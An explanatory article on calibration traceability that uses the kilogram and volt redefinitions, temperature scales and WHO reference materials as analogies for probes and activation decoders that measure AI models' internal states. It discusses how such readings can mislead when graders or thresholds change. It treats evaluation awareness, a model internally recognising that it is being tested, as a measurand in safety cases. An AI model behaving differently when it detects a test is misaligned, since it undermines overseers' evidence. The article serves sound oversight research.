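# Calibration traceability for instruments that read AI models' internal states

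## What are calibration, traceability and an activation reading?

Calibration traceability lets people compare a weight, a voltage or a blood-sugar level measured in one laboratory with one measured in another, or with one measured thirty years before. A documented series of comparisons links each result to a reference that both sides accept. Metrology, the science of measurement, has built much of its international system around this idea. Hall (2025), in *Modelling Metrological Traceability*, places its emergence late in the twentieth century; metrologists gave it a dictionary entry in 1984 and added uncertainty to the definition in 1993.

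AI researchers now have instruments that could benefit from similar traceability. Some are small classifiers that test for a property in a language model's internal states, and others translate those states into English. Developers offer the readings as evidence that a model is safe. No laboratory or standards body appears to have published a traceability scheme for such readings, so any account of one has to extrapolate from physical measurements such as weight and voltage. The terms used for those measurements therefore need explaining first.

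Most of these terms are defined in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains on behalf of eight international organisations. The definitions metrologists cite today come from the corrected third edition (JCGM, 2012).

### Calibration, in two senses

A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. "The length of this steel rod" is too vague a description of one, because the rod grows as it warms. In an example from JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand*, the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C but the rod is at 23 °C, so the person measuring it has to apply a correction.

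Calibration compares an instrument's readings with reference values of known uncertainty, so that later readings can become results. It has two steps, which Hall illustrates with a balance that reads too high or too low by a fixed amount. Put some numbers to it. A technician places a reference weight on the pan. Its certificate gives 1000.001 g and the balance shows 1000.004 g, so the balance reads 0.003 g too high. That is the first step. The second step is to use this offset from then on: an unknown object that shows 742.318 g has a mass of 742.315 g. In symbols,

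M = x − (x_cal − m_std) + leftover errors,

where M is the unknown mass, x the reading for the unknown object, x_cal the reading for the reference weight and m_std the mass on the certificate. The leftover errors include the random scatter of both readings. They also include whatever error the certificate value had, and this error now sits inside every weighing that anyone does with the balance. Nobody has touched the balance itself, incidentally. JCGM separates calibration from adjustment, which means altering the instrument.

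In machine learning, "calibration" has a different meaning. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the messages it marks as 90% likely to be deceptive, about 90% are. This is called confidence calibration, and a classifier can have it without being calibrated in the metrologist's sense, and vice versa.

Suppose a classifier raises an alarm on 90% of deceptive messages and on 10% of honest ones. In a test set that is half deceptive, nine alarms in ten are right, so attaching "90%" to each alarm is exactly correct. In ordinary use, where perhaps one message in a hundred is deceptive, the same alarm is right one time in twelve. The classifier has not changed, but its confidence is no longer calibrated. A bigger problem for traceability is that the calibration check compares the classifier's probabilities with labels but does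 not compare the labels with anything else. If the people who wrote the labels had an odd idea of deception, the classifier can reproduce that idea by matching their labels perfectly.

### Traceability belongs to a result

JCGM defines metrological traceability as a property of a measurement result. A result is traceable when a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" relates it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. The reference may be a unit such as the kilogram in its practical realisation, a physical standard, or a measurement procedure.

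Under this definition, only measurement results can be traceable, not thermometers or laboratories, although people often describe them that way. Possolo, Bruce and Watters make the same point in *Metrological Traceability*, a guide to the policy of NIST, the US national measurement institute. They add that having an instrument calibrated, even by NIST, is not enough to make its results traceable. Even an excellent, recently calibrated balance gives untraceable results if its user keeps no record of how they used it.

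To support a claim of traceability, Possolo and colleagues ask the provider of a result to define the property measured, describe the measuring system, and give a value with a documented evaluation of its uncertainty. The provider must also specify the reference as it was at the time of the comparison, and keep checking both the instrument and the reference. The provider is responsible for supporting the claim, and the user of the result decides whether that support is good enough.

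Hall remarks that documentation is an odd thing to find in a scientific definition. He explains that traceability has a social purpose as well as a scientific one, since outsiders need to be able to audit each stage of the chain. In a later essay, Hall (2026) suggests thinking of traceability as what preserves the meaning of a result when people share it.

### A chain of three weighings

The remaining ingredient is uncertainty. Standard uncertainty is the spread of values that one can reasonably attribute to the measurand, expressed as a standard deviation. (Metrologists still argue about the underlying concept. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its two working groups failed to agree on redefining measurement uncertainty as a kind of doubt, and the draft of the next VIM keeps the old wording.)

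In an invented but realistic traceability chain, a national institute holds a 1 kg standard. A calibration laboratory compares its reference weight with that standard, then compares a customer's working weight with the reference weight.

| Link | What the comparison found | Resulting mass | Uncertainty of this link | Uncertainty so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standard | value on its certificate | 1 kg + 0.12 mg | 0.05 mg | 0.05 mg |
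| Laboratory reference | 0.85 mg heavier than the national standard | 1 kg + 0.97 mg | 0.20 mg | 0.21 mg |
| Working weight | 1.40 mg lighter than the laboratory reference | 1 kg − 0.43 mg | 0.40 mg | 0.45 mg |

The last column combines the links as the root of the sum of squares:

u = √(0.05² + 0.20² + 0.40²) = √0.2025 = 0.45 mg.

Simple addition would give 0.65 mg, which is too pessimistic because independent errors often partly cancel. The rule is a special case of a more general law of propagation, and it holds here because the errors are independent and each link's error carries through in full. JCGM notes that the total can only grow along the chain.

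Because the uncertainties are squared before they are added, the largest one has a disproportionate effect on the total. The last comparison accounts for 79% of the sum under the root and the national standard for about 1%. If the institute acquired a perfect standard, the customer's uncertainty would fall only from 0.450 mg to 0.447 mg. Halving the uncertainty of the last comparison would reduce it to 0.29 mg. Money is therefore better spent on improving the bottom of this chain than the top.

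Suppose the laboratory now loses the certificate for its reference weight. It still knows that the working weight is 1.40 mg lighter than the reference, give or take 0.40 mg. If it then treats the reference as exactly 1 kg, it will report 1 kg − 1.40 mg with an uncertainty of 0.40 mg. The stated uncertainty has dropped from 0.45 mg to 0.40 mg even though the laboratory has less information, and the value has moved by 0.97 mg, more than twice the new uncertainty. Leaving an unknown term out of the sum treats it as zero, which makes a broken chain look more reliable than an intact one.

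If the laboratory can still show that its reference weight belongs to accuracy class E2, it can fall back on the tolerance for that class, which the supplier ProSciTech lists as ±1.6 mg at 1 kg. Treating every value in that range as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 1.6/√3, or 0.92 mg, and raises the total to about 1.0 mg. If the laboratory cannot show even the class, it has no defensible number to fill the gap, and the customer's result is traceable only to the laboratory's own reference weight.

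Comparisons can be good even where traceability is poor, as long as the conditions stay fixed and the instrument's errors are simple. When someone weighs two objects on the same balance after a single calibration and takes the difference, the balance's offset and the reference weight's error appear in both results and cancel. Hall works through this case and one in which the technician recalibrates between the two weighings. The reference weight's error still cancels in the second case, but the scatter of the two calibrations does not. He also warns that the full cancellation depends on a simple model of the balance, with one constant offset. A balance whose error grew with the load would behave differently.

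### The wrong quantity, traceably measured

Traceability does not show that anyone measured the right thing. In a note to its definition, JCGM says that traceability guarantees neither an uncertainty small enough for the purpose nor "an absence of mistakes". Possolo and colleagues make the first point official NIST policy, because traceability puts no limit on how large the uncertainty may be.

The second half is more troubling for AI. The JCGM entry on the measurand notes that the quantity being measured may not be the one intended. Its example is a voltmeter that draws current from a battery and so lowers the voltage it is meant to measure. An electrician who knows the internal resistances can calculate the undisturbed voltage, because physics supplies the relation between the two quantities. Where no such relation exists, a flawless chain of calibrations can still produce a precise measurement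 of the wrong quantity. For example, weighing a ring on a traceable balance doesn't show how much of it is gold.

### Activations, probes and decoders

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for every token position. Each of these lists is called an activation. An activation is identified by its model, text, layer and token position, and changing any of these changes the numbers.

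A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to detect a property from activations. They collect activations from labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and use them to fit a set of weights. The probe multiplies each number in a new activation by its weight, adds up the products and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The probe's operating point is this threshold together with the resulting rates of missed cases and false alarms.

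Unlike a probe, which produces a score, an activation decoder produces words. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens are all decoders, though they work on different principles. A decoder might turn one activation into a phrase such as "this looks like a test". A grader, often another language model with written instructions, must then decide whether the phrase counts as evidence of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model being studied internally recognizes, whether or not it says so, that it is in a test. The published result is usually the percentage of transcripts in which the grader found such evidence.

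Strictly, the yes-or-no part of an activation reading is not a measurement under the current vocabulary. It reports a nominal property, one that sorts things into classes with no order among them, and JCGM's entry *2.1 measurement* excludes such properties. Possolo and colleagues allow that a classification can be traceable, though never to the international system of units; it needs a reference that the relevant community recognises. They also allow its uncertainty to be expressed as probabilities, such as a 93% probability that a certain position in a strand of DNA holds adenine. The official vocabulary is moving the same way. ISO/IEC's draft *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, has a new chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with its own entries for calibration and traceability. JCGM's working group on uncertainty has also begun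 to look at AI classification, and held a workshop on AI in November 2025.

A count of classified items still needs a reference for the classification. Possolo and colleagues describe a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells. The number 63 needs no special reference, but identifying a cell as a neutrophil does. They suggest a standard made of varied images of real neutrophils with a description of the identifying features, and they give the count an uncertainty of 8. A published rate of evaluation awareness is also a count of this sort. The items counted are sentences from a decoder, and the nearest thing to a standard is the grader's instructions at the time, which can change.

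### Two readings, eight months apart

These readings matter because they can be used in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to run inside the company because it behaved well in tests, and that the tests are informative because the model rarely believed it was being tested. The evidence for the second claim could be a decoder reading.

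Suppose a developer reports evaluation awareness in 12% of 1,000 transcripts in March, and in 4% of 1,000 transcripts from a successor model in November. Sampling alone gives the two figures standard uncertainties of about 1.0 and 0.6 percentage points, and their difference has a standard uncertainty of about 1.2 points. The drop of 8 points is nearly seven times that, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain it.

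But between March and November the developer replaced the model, trained a new decoder to fit it, switched to a newer grader and raised the threshold for counting a transcript. Each change could move the percentage, and the figure of 1.2 points doesn't account for any of them. The laboratory with the lost certificate had the same problem when it reported 0.40 mg. Suppose someone ran the November grader, with the November threshold, over the decoder's output from March and got 5%. Then 7 of the 8 points would have come from the grading and at most one from everything else, including the model. This check is possible only if someone kept the March output.

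JCGM calls results "comparable" only if they are traceable to the same reference. The Earth–Moon distance and the distance from Paris to London are comparable, despite their very different sizes, because both are traceable to the metre. Sharing a percent sign does not make the 12% and the 4% comparable in this sense. The obvious remedy is to hold everything except the model fixed, as when weighing two objects on one balance. This is difficult with a probe or decoder because researchers usually train the instrument on one model's activations, and a new model may need a new instrument.

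## How did the kilogram and the volt change definition without breaking old results?

On 20 May 2019, metrologists retired the metal cylinder that had defined the kilogram since 1889, along with two reference values that nearly all precise measurements of voltage and resistance depended on. Most owners of balances and voltmeters did not have to do anything. The kilogram stayed the same size, as far as anyone could measure, but it was hard to get laboratories to agree on the new version. For the volt, which changed by about one part in ten million, the hard part was making sure that everyone switched together.

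### A kilogram that could not be wrong

The International Prototype of the Kilogram is a cylinder of platinum-iridium alloy kept at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) outside Paris. Until 2019 its mass was 1 kg by definition, with no uncertainty. If someone had chipped it, its mass would still have been 1 kg, and the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have increased slightly.

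Even this definition depended on a cleaning procedure. The metal collects roughly a microgram of surface contamination a year, and Richard (2016) explains in *Foundation for the redefinition of the kilogram* that the prototype counted as exactly 1 kg only immediately after a prescribed cleaning and washing. When BIPM staff washed it in 2014, for the first time in 22 years, it lost 17 µg.

To limit wear, the staff handled the prototype as little as possible. Between the mid-1940s and 2014 they brought it out for only one general check, from 1988 to 1992. In these checks they compared it with six official copies and found that many of the copies had gained mass relative to it, by about 50 µg a century. Nobody could tell whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter, because weighing one cylinder against another gives only the difference between them.

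The trend was gone in 2014, when *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) found that the copies had changed by an average of 1 µg relative to the prototype since the previous check. But the same campaign revealed a worse problem. BIPM used a separate set of working standards for everyday calibrations, and all of them had lost between 18 and 88 µg, so the bureau had been assigning values 35 µg too high. That error was five times the standard uncertainty of 7 µg that BIPM had stated for its mass scale in 2013.

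The staff had been comparing the working standards with one another, so they noticed when one drifted relative to the rest but could not detect the loss that all of them shared. The most heavily used standards had lost the most mass, which suggests wear.

The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises BIPM, then had to decide what to do about the old results. CIPM (2015) noted that BIPM would update its certificates for 1 kg standards from 2003 to 2013, and recommended that institutes correct their measurements of the Planck constant and consider which customers to inform. It left the published comparisons between institutes unchanged. The size of the correction depended on the calibration date, so a customer needed a dated certificate to work it out. According to PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from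 Germany's national institute, the correction grew roughly linearly from about −4 µg for a calibration in 2003 to −35 µg for one in 2013. A calibration from 2008 therefore needed a correction of about −20 µg.

### Replacing the cylinder with a constant

The Planck constant, h, is a constant of nature with the unit kg·m²/s. Once the metre and the second are defined independently, fixing the numerical value of h defines the kilogram. Laboratories must still determine the mass of a metal weight from the constant, and there are two ways to do this.

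One is the Kibble balance, which works in two steps. First, an experimenter hangs the mass m from a coil of wire in a magnetic field and adjusts the current I until the magnetic force holds the mass up:

m g = B L I,

where g is the local acceleration of gravity, B the strength of the field and L the length of the wire. B and L are hard to measure well. So the experimenter removes the mass, moves the coil through the same field at a speed v, and reads the voltage U that appears across it, which is B L v. Combining the two steps eliminates B L:

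m g v = U I.

The experimenter measures the voltage and the current using two quantum effects, described below, whose equations contain the Planck constant, h. The mass is then m = h N f₁f₂ / (4 g v), where f₁ and f₂ are microwave frequencies and N is a whole number known from the set-up.

The X-ray crystal density method uses a nearly perfect sphere of silicon-28. Measurements of the sphere's volume and the spacing between its atoms give the number of atoms, and the Planck constant, h, gives the mass of each. Corrections account for the surface layer and for defects in the crystal. This method and the Kibble balance have so little in common that the same mistake is unlikely to affect both.

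In 2005 five metrologists proposed redefining the kilogram by a constant immediately. Richard reports that the two methods then disagreed by nearly one part in a million, which is almost 1 mg on a kilogram. Under the proposal, mass laboratories would have kept using the prototype with a "conventional mass" of exactly 1 kg, although the constant would have defined the official kilogram. The mass specialists objected, and their committee, the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities, later set conditions for the change. It asked for at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, with "consistent values of the Planck constant" and relative standard uncertainties of at most 5 parts in 10⁸, one of which had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸ (CCM, 2013). It also wanted the mass standards in these experiments compared with the prototype as directly as possible, and the procedures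 for passing on the new kilogram validated.

The experiments became precise enough but did not quite agree. Two of the best results from 2017 differed by the equivalent of 71 µg on a kilogram, about four times their combined standard uncertainty. CCM (2017) still listed its conditions as met. It omits the word "consistent" when it restates the condition on experiments, though it says in a separate paragraph that the most recent precise results "do not pass the standard chi-squared test of consistency".

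To some extent, the committee did move the goalposts. But it published the failed test in the same document, and it expected the final value of h to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. The task group that calculated this value multiplied every experiment's uncertainty by 1.7 to allow for the disagreement. The committee also said that institutes with their own realisation of the kilogram should not pass it on directly until the results agreed.

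### Where the uncertainty went

The General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member states decide on changes to the units, approved the change in November 2018. CGPM (2018) fixed the Planck constant h at exactly 6.626 070 15 × 10⁻³⁴ J s from 20 May 2019. Experimenters had measured the relation between h and the mass of the prototype kilogram to about 1 part in 10⁸. The prototype's mass had been exact by definition, so the uncertainty was in h. Fixing h moved the uncertainty to the prototype's mass, where it amounted to 10 µg, but made no experiment more precise. The kelvin, the unit of temperature, changed in the same way on the same day.

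| Quantity | Relative standard uncertainty before 20 May 2019 | From 20 May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the prototype | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Planck constant | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Temperature of water's triple point | 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Boltzmann constant | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

Suppose a laboratory owned a weight that BIPM had compared with the prototype to within 3.5 µg. The redefinition gave the prototype's own mass an uncertainty of 10 µg, which raised the weight's uncertainty in kilograms to √(3.5² + 10²) = 10.6 µg. Comparisons between two such weights were unaffected, because the shared 10 µg cancels in the difference.

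### The consensus value

In principle, any institute with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere can now realise the kilogram. If each institute used its own result while the results still disagreed, the mass on a certificate would depend on which country issued it. So since February 2021 they have all used an agreed "consensus value". *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (Davidson, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this value as effectively the world's best estimate of the kilogram.

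Every few years the institutes determine the mass of some weights with their own experiments and send them to BIPM for comparison. Stock, Conceição and colleagues (2026), in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations*, report on the latest round, which had ten participants. Each round produces a mean offset from the old, prototype-based scale, and the consensus value starts from the plain average of the last three:

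(−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7) / 3 = −14.9 µg.

The value then in force was −7 µg, so moving to the average would have meant a change of −7.9 µg. But the committee can limit any one change to 5 µg, to keep the scale from shifting abruptly as institutes join or improve their equipment. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, explain that it did so here. Since 1 March 2026, the old prototype has therefore been assigned a mass of 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. The committee accepted a difference of 2.9 µg from the average, which is small compared with that uncertainty.

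BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025) instructs users to subtract 5 µg from masses based on the 2023 consensus value and 12 µg from masses based on the prototype. Anyone who tracks a weight over time needs these corrections. For example, a weight might be certified as 1 kg + 100 µg in 2018 and 1 kg + 93 µg in April 2026. The 2018 value becomes 1 kg + 88 µg on the 2026 scale, so the weight has gained 5 µg, although the uncorrected certificates suggest a loss of 7 µg.

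All these offsets start from the mass of the retired prototype, a value BIPM still maintains through its working standards. The bureau has changed how it uses these standards so that it can detect the kind of shared wear it missed before. Of the twelve standards, six are used daily, three are used once a year to check those six, and the last three are used only once every five years. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty from any remaining drift at 5 µg for 2019 to 2025.

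The institutes' results seem to be converging. In the 2021 comparison, the Canadian and German results, the two with the smallest uncertainties, were 50 µg apart, or 2.8 times their combined standard uncertainty. In the latest round they were 28 µg apart, or about 1.5 times their combined uncertainty. The consensus value will lapse when the committee judges the agreement satisfactory, but the committee has set no date for that.

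### An agreed volt, 1990 to 2019

Electrical metrologists had a different problem. Their best instruments agreed with one another far better than anyone could relate them to the official units.

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Under microwaves of frequency f it produces a voltage of exactly

V = n f / K_J,

where n is a whole number and K_J, the Josephson constant, is the same for every junction. The quantum Hall effect does something similar for resistance. A very thin, very cold layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field has a resistance of R_K/n, where R_K is the von Klitzing constant. Theory gives both constants in terms of h and the charge of the electron, e: K_J = 2e/h and R_K = h/e².

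To turn a frequency into volts, a laboratory needs a value for K_J. The volt depended on the ampere, which was defined by the force between two infinitely long wires. Experiments based on that definition could not determine K_J precisely enough, so countries chose their own values. Shortly before the reform, Taylor's *New Measurement Standards for 1990* reported four different volt standards based on the Josephson effect. *Electrical Units in the New SI*, by Fletcher, Rietveld and colleagues, reports that national units differed by up to a few parts in a million.

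The solution was to agree on a value before physicists had settled the true one. CIPM (1988) adopted 483 597.9 GHz/V as the conventional value of the Josephson constant, K_J-90, and told laboratories to use it from 1 January 1990, "and not before". A companion recommendation, CIPM (1988), did the same for the von Klitzing constant, at 25 812.807 Ω. The change was large for some countries. In the United States, according to NIST (1989), it moved the national volt by 9.264 parts per million and the ohm by 1.69. The change in the volt amounts to about 93 µV on a 10 volt standard.

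The committee estimated that a voltage based on K_J-90 had a standard uncertainty of 4 parts in 10⁷ relative to the official volt, or 4 µV in 10 V. Two Josephson systems side by side can agree to within 3 nV in 10 V, less than a thousandth of that uncertainty. Laboratories could now compare their results very closely, but they had put off the question of accuracy. This was sensible because any error in K_J-90 would be the same everywhere, so a single correction could later remove it from every result. Fletcher and colleagues doubt that the mismatch with the official units ever caused a problem in practical calibration.

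### The step of 2019

When the General Conference fixed h and e, it also fixed the Josephson constant (K_J) and the von Klitzing constant (R_K), and abolished their 1990 values. CCEM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the ampere* (2019), the official instructions for realising the electrical units, gives the new values as K_J = 483 597.848 416 984 GHz/V and R_K = 25 812.807 459 3045 Ω.

Take a 10 volt standard whose voltage has not changed. The same junction at the same frequency still matches it, so n and f stay as they were and only the divisor is different:

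V_new = V_old × K_J-90 / K_J = 10 V × (1 + 1.06665 × 10⁻⁷) = 10.000 001 067 V.

The certificate value rises by 0.107 parts per million, or 1.07 µV. The number goes up because the unit has become smaller. Resistance is proportional to R_K, so there the ratio is the other way up:

R_new = R_old × R_K / R_K-90 = R_old × (1 + 1.7793 × 10⁻⁸).

The resistance step is 0.018 parts per million, or 18 nΩ on a 1 ohm resistor. Currents rise by the difference between the voltage and resistance steps, which is 0.089 parts per million. Power, which is voltage times current, rises by 0.196 parts per million.

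The kilogram had no such step because metrologists chose the value of h to avoid one, so the electrical units had to change instead. From the formulas above, h = 4/(K_J² R_K), so keeping both 1990 values would have made h smaller by 0.196 parts per million and shifted the kilogram by about 196 µg. Mass laboratories were worried about tens of micrograms, while most voltmeters could not detect the electrical step.

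Before the change, the committee for electricity and magnetism advised users on when to act (CCEM, 2017). Its rule compares the relative step, d, with the instrument's expanded uncertainty, U, which is twice its standard uncertainty. If U is at least 2.5 d, the user can wait for the next routine calibration. If U is smaller, the user has to correct the old value or recalibrate before relying on the standard again. When U is exactly 2.5 d, the neglected step equals 0.8 standard uncertainties, and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contains it 87% of the time. The committee accepted this loss as insignificant.

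The volt's step of about 0.1 parts per million was too small to matter for a high-end digital voltmeter, which is good to a few parts in a million. The revision mattered only for quantum standards, the best resistors, and the best Zener references, electronic devices that hold a steady voltage. Britain's national laboratory calibrates 10 volt Zeners to 0.02 parts per million, according to NPL's *The revision of SI units* (2019), so the step was five times its best uncertainty. Even in these Zeners the step soon became hard to see, because a stable Zener varies by a similar amount over the medium term, as Fletcher and colleagues show. They warn against mixing old and new values when estimating drift, since a steady Zener would then appear to have gained 1.07 µV.

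### Standards without a chain of objects

Metrologists call the Josephson and quantum Hall devices intrinsic standards because they realise units from physical constants, so their owners do not need to send them away for comparison with better ones. CCEM requires that a "primary method" has an operation that can be completely described and understood, that its uncertainty can be stated in full, and that it does not need a reference standard of the same quantity. A Josephson system meets these requirements, but it still needs a known frequency, traceable to the second, and a user who can show that it is working properly.

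It also depends on the theory being right. If K_J were not exactly 2e/h, every junction in the world would give the wrong voltage, even if they all agreed. Strong evidence supports the relation, but it is not part of the definition.

Kibble balances and silicon spheres are also primary methods, but they have needed a consensus value for more than five years, so doing without a chain of reference objects does not guarantee agreement. Josephson systems are trusted because they agreed to a few parts in 10¹⁰ when people compared them directly, whereas realisations of the kilogram still differ by a few parts in 10⁸. Agreement without a chain of reference objects is an even more distant prospect for probes and activation decoders, because no known constant of nature fixes how strongly a model represents "this is a test".

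### Rules for an orderly change

Metrologists followed much the same practices in both replacements. They don't seem to have published these practices as a single list, so the wording here is inferred from what they did. Applying the practices to AI instruments is an analogy.

The old reference has to be in working order when the new one is ready, so that the two can be compared before the old one is retired. In 2014, BIPM took out the prototype kilogram so that institutes measuring the Planck constant, h, could link their weights to it, to within 3.5 µg. After the redefinition, BIPM still included data traceable to the prototype as one of the three sets it averaged for the initial consensus value. In the earlier example, running the November grader on the March output would be an overlap of this kind.

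Independent checks need to be able to fail in different ways. BIPM's working standards agreed fairly well with one another while all of them lost mass, and two graders built on the same language model might drift together just as easily. It also helps to write down beforehand how closely the checks must agree. The mass committee's 2013 wording is on record, so anyone can see that the committee missed its own target.

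Users need a published statement of the size and direction of the change, with some guidance on when they can ignore it. Direction is easy to get wrong. Someone who subtracted 1.07 µV from the value on a 10 volt certificate instead of adding it would have doubled the error to 2.13 µV.

All laboratories switched on the same date, so anyone can tell from a certificate's date which convention it uses. A laboratory that switched a month early, even to the better value, would have disagreed with all the others until that date.

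*Notice to users.* NPL told its customers that the six months between the decision and the start date were meant to allow a smooth transition, and that it expected them to need no action. However, Fletcher and colleagues point out that many laboratories run commercial Josephson systems whose software contains the old constant, and that the users may not have the source code. A laboratory that updated its paperwork but not the constant would have kept issuing voltages based on the 1990 value while labelling them as 2019 volts.

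## How do scales stay comparable when the reference runs out or is a procedure?

Many scales in hospitals and factories depend on either a stock of freeze-dried material, which laboratories gradually use up, or a set of instructions. These scales are better guides for calibrating activation readings than the kilogram and the volt, which now depend on constants of nature.

### Temperature as a recipe

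Temperature is an intermediate case. Physics defines it without reference to any particular instrument, but measuring it exactly as defined is slow and difficult. So metrologists agree on a procedure that gives very nearly the same values. The current one is the International Temperature Scale of 1990, which Mangum (1990) describes in *Special Report on the International Temperature Scale of 1990*. The scale assigns exact temperatures to events such as the freezing of zinc (692.677 K), specifies which thermometers to use between these fixed points, and gives equations for converting their readings into temperatures. Over most of the practical range, the thermometer is a coil of pure platinum, whose electrical resistance rises as it warms.

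The scale took effect on 1 January 1990, the same day as the agreed volt, and replaced one from 1968. The older scale had turned out to disagree with thermodynamic temperature. It was also hard to reproduce between about 630 and 1064 °C, where it relied on a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that produces a small voltage when heated.

Water at 100 °C on the 1968 temperature scale is at 99.974 °C on the 1990 scale, although its physical temperature is the same. To convert an old reading, a user adds the difference between the scales at that temperature. *Conversion of temperatures and thermodynamic properties to the basis of the International Temperature Scale* (Goldberg and Weir, 1992) tabulates these differences for the scales of 1927, 1948 and 1968. At 100 °C the difference is −0.026 °C for both the 1948 and 1968 scales. At 300 °C it is −0.039 °C for the 1968 scale but +0.034 °C for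 the 1948 scale, so a user who doesn't know which scale a reading is on can't tell whether the correction should raise or lower it. Converting old kelvin values can introduce a smaller error, because many authors between about 1945 and 1955 added 273.16 to the Celsius temperature instead of the modern 273.15.

Quantities calculated from temperatures need more care. Heat capacity is the heat needed per degree, so it depends on the size of a degree, not the offset. In the 1992 tables, the correction to the 1968 scale changes from −0.08 °C at 640 °C to −0.03 °C at 650 °C. Ten degrees on the old scale are therefore 10.05 on the new one, and a heat capacity measured in that range falls by about half a percent. Goldberg and Weir advise people with very accurate data to convert the original temperatures and redo the analysis, because a published curve has smoothed out some of the detail. For most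 results, the correction is smaller than the measurement error and can be ignored.

The conversion also turned out to be wrong in places. In an addendum, Goldberg and Weir report that eight laboratories had remeasured the differences between the scales from 630 to 1064 °C. At 760 °C the official table gave a difference of +0.36 °C, but the formula fitted to the new measurements gives +0.04 °C, so converting a reading of 760 °C with the official table probably made it less accurate. NIST now publishes a table that uses values revised in 1994. Part of the problem was that the 1968 scale was hard to reproduce in this range, and Goldberg and Weir note that the official differences had more decimal places than any realisation of that scale could justify. The original readings should therefore stay on file, with the converted values and the name of the table used.

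Mangum also warns that the new scale could affect other standards. Laboratories keep their standard resistors in constant-temperature baths because resistance changes with temperature. A bath that was at 30.000 °C on the old scale should read 29.993 °C on the new one. A technician who turned the bath up to read 30.000 °C again would warm the resistor and change its resistance.

Metrologists have since measured how far the 1990 scale departs from thermodynamic temperature, and the BIPM publishes formulas for the difference. They have not changed the scale itself, so thermometers calibrated to it stay comparable. Scientists who need values closer to thermodynamic temperature can apply the formulas.

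### Standards that laboratories use up

In the 1890s, French producers made an effective diphtheria antitoxin from the blood of horses, but an English attempt failed, apparently because the serum was too weak. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* recounts that Paul Ehrlich solved this problem by keeping one preparation as a standard, measuring its strength in units, and comparing later batches with it. The World Health Organization (WHO) still works this way. Its expert committee assigns an arbitrary value in international units to a particular batch of material. If an ampoule from that batch is labelled 100 units, one unit is a hundredth of the activity it contains.

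Laboratories use up the ampoules, and the committee then replaces them with a new batch, whose value comes from comparison with the old one. This happens often. NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026) lists 12 new or replacement standards and reagents from one meeting.

Each comparison between an old reference batch and its replacement adds some error. If the errors are independent and 1% each, ten replacements add √10 × 1%, or about 3.2%. If the errors are all in the same direction, they add 10%. By then the first batch is usually gone, so nobody can check against it.

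Thromboplastin, a reagent that makes blood plasma clot, has a well-documented history of this kind. Clinics use it to monitor patients on warfarin and similar drugs. Different thromboplastins give different clotting times for the same patient, so each has a sensitivity index (ISI), which converts the time to a common scale called the international normalized ratio (INR):

INR = (patient's clotting time / normal clotting time)^ISI.

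If a patient's plasma clots in 24 seconds, where 12 is normal, and the reagent's index is 1.08, the INR is (24/12)^1.08 = 2.11. The index passes from batch to batch in the same way as an international unit, although it is not one. WHO set the index of the first reference thromboplastin at exactly 1.0 in 1976.

WHO then kept parallel standards made from human, rabbit and, at first, bovine tissue, according to *Defining a metrologically traceable and sustainable calibration hierarchy of international normalized ratio* (van den Besselaar, Stavelin and colleagues, 2024). Each replacement was assigned the average of the values obtained from all the existing standards, which mixed the errors of the different lines. If comparison with the human standard gives 1.08 and comparison with the rabbit standard gives 1.14, the new batch is assigned 1.11, which agrees with neither, and later batches inherit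 the discrepancy. The gap between the human and rabbit values grew with each replacement. After one earlier replacement, patients' INRs measured in Britain with a common commercial reagent shifted by 4.3%.

### A replacement in 2024

In *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization International Standard*, van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026) describe the latest replacement. They compared the new batch only with the old human standard, and WHO plans no successor for the rabbit one. Two trained operators in each of four laboratories (Leiden, Mannheim, Milan and Sheffield) timed the clotting by hand. On each of ten days, they used both reagents to test fresh plasma from two healthy people and six patients, which gave each operator about 80 pairs of clotting times.

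Each operator's pairs, plotted on logarithmic axes, fall close to a straight line. Multiplying the line's slope by the old standard's index of 1.11 gives the index of the new batch. The first operator's slope, for example, was 0.9952, which gave an index of 1.10. The eight results ranged from 1.04 to 1.12, with a mean of 1.08 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.11. WHO accepted the batch in October 2025.

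In a companion paper, *Measurement uncertainty of ISO 17511:2020 compliant and globally standardized PT/INR test results*, van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026) give the index a standard deviation of 0.030, compared with 0.063 for its predecessor. They credit operator training and the use of a single reference. The improvement is real but applies only to the latest link in the chain, because all eight operators used 1.11 for the old standard. If that figure is 2% too high, their results are all 2% too high, and the spread among them does not change. Similarly, the BIPM working standards wore down together, so the differences among them did not reveal their error.

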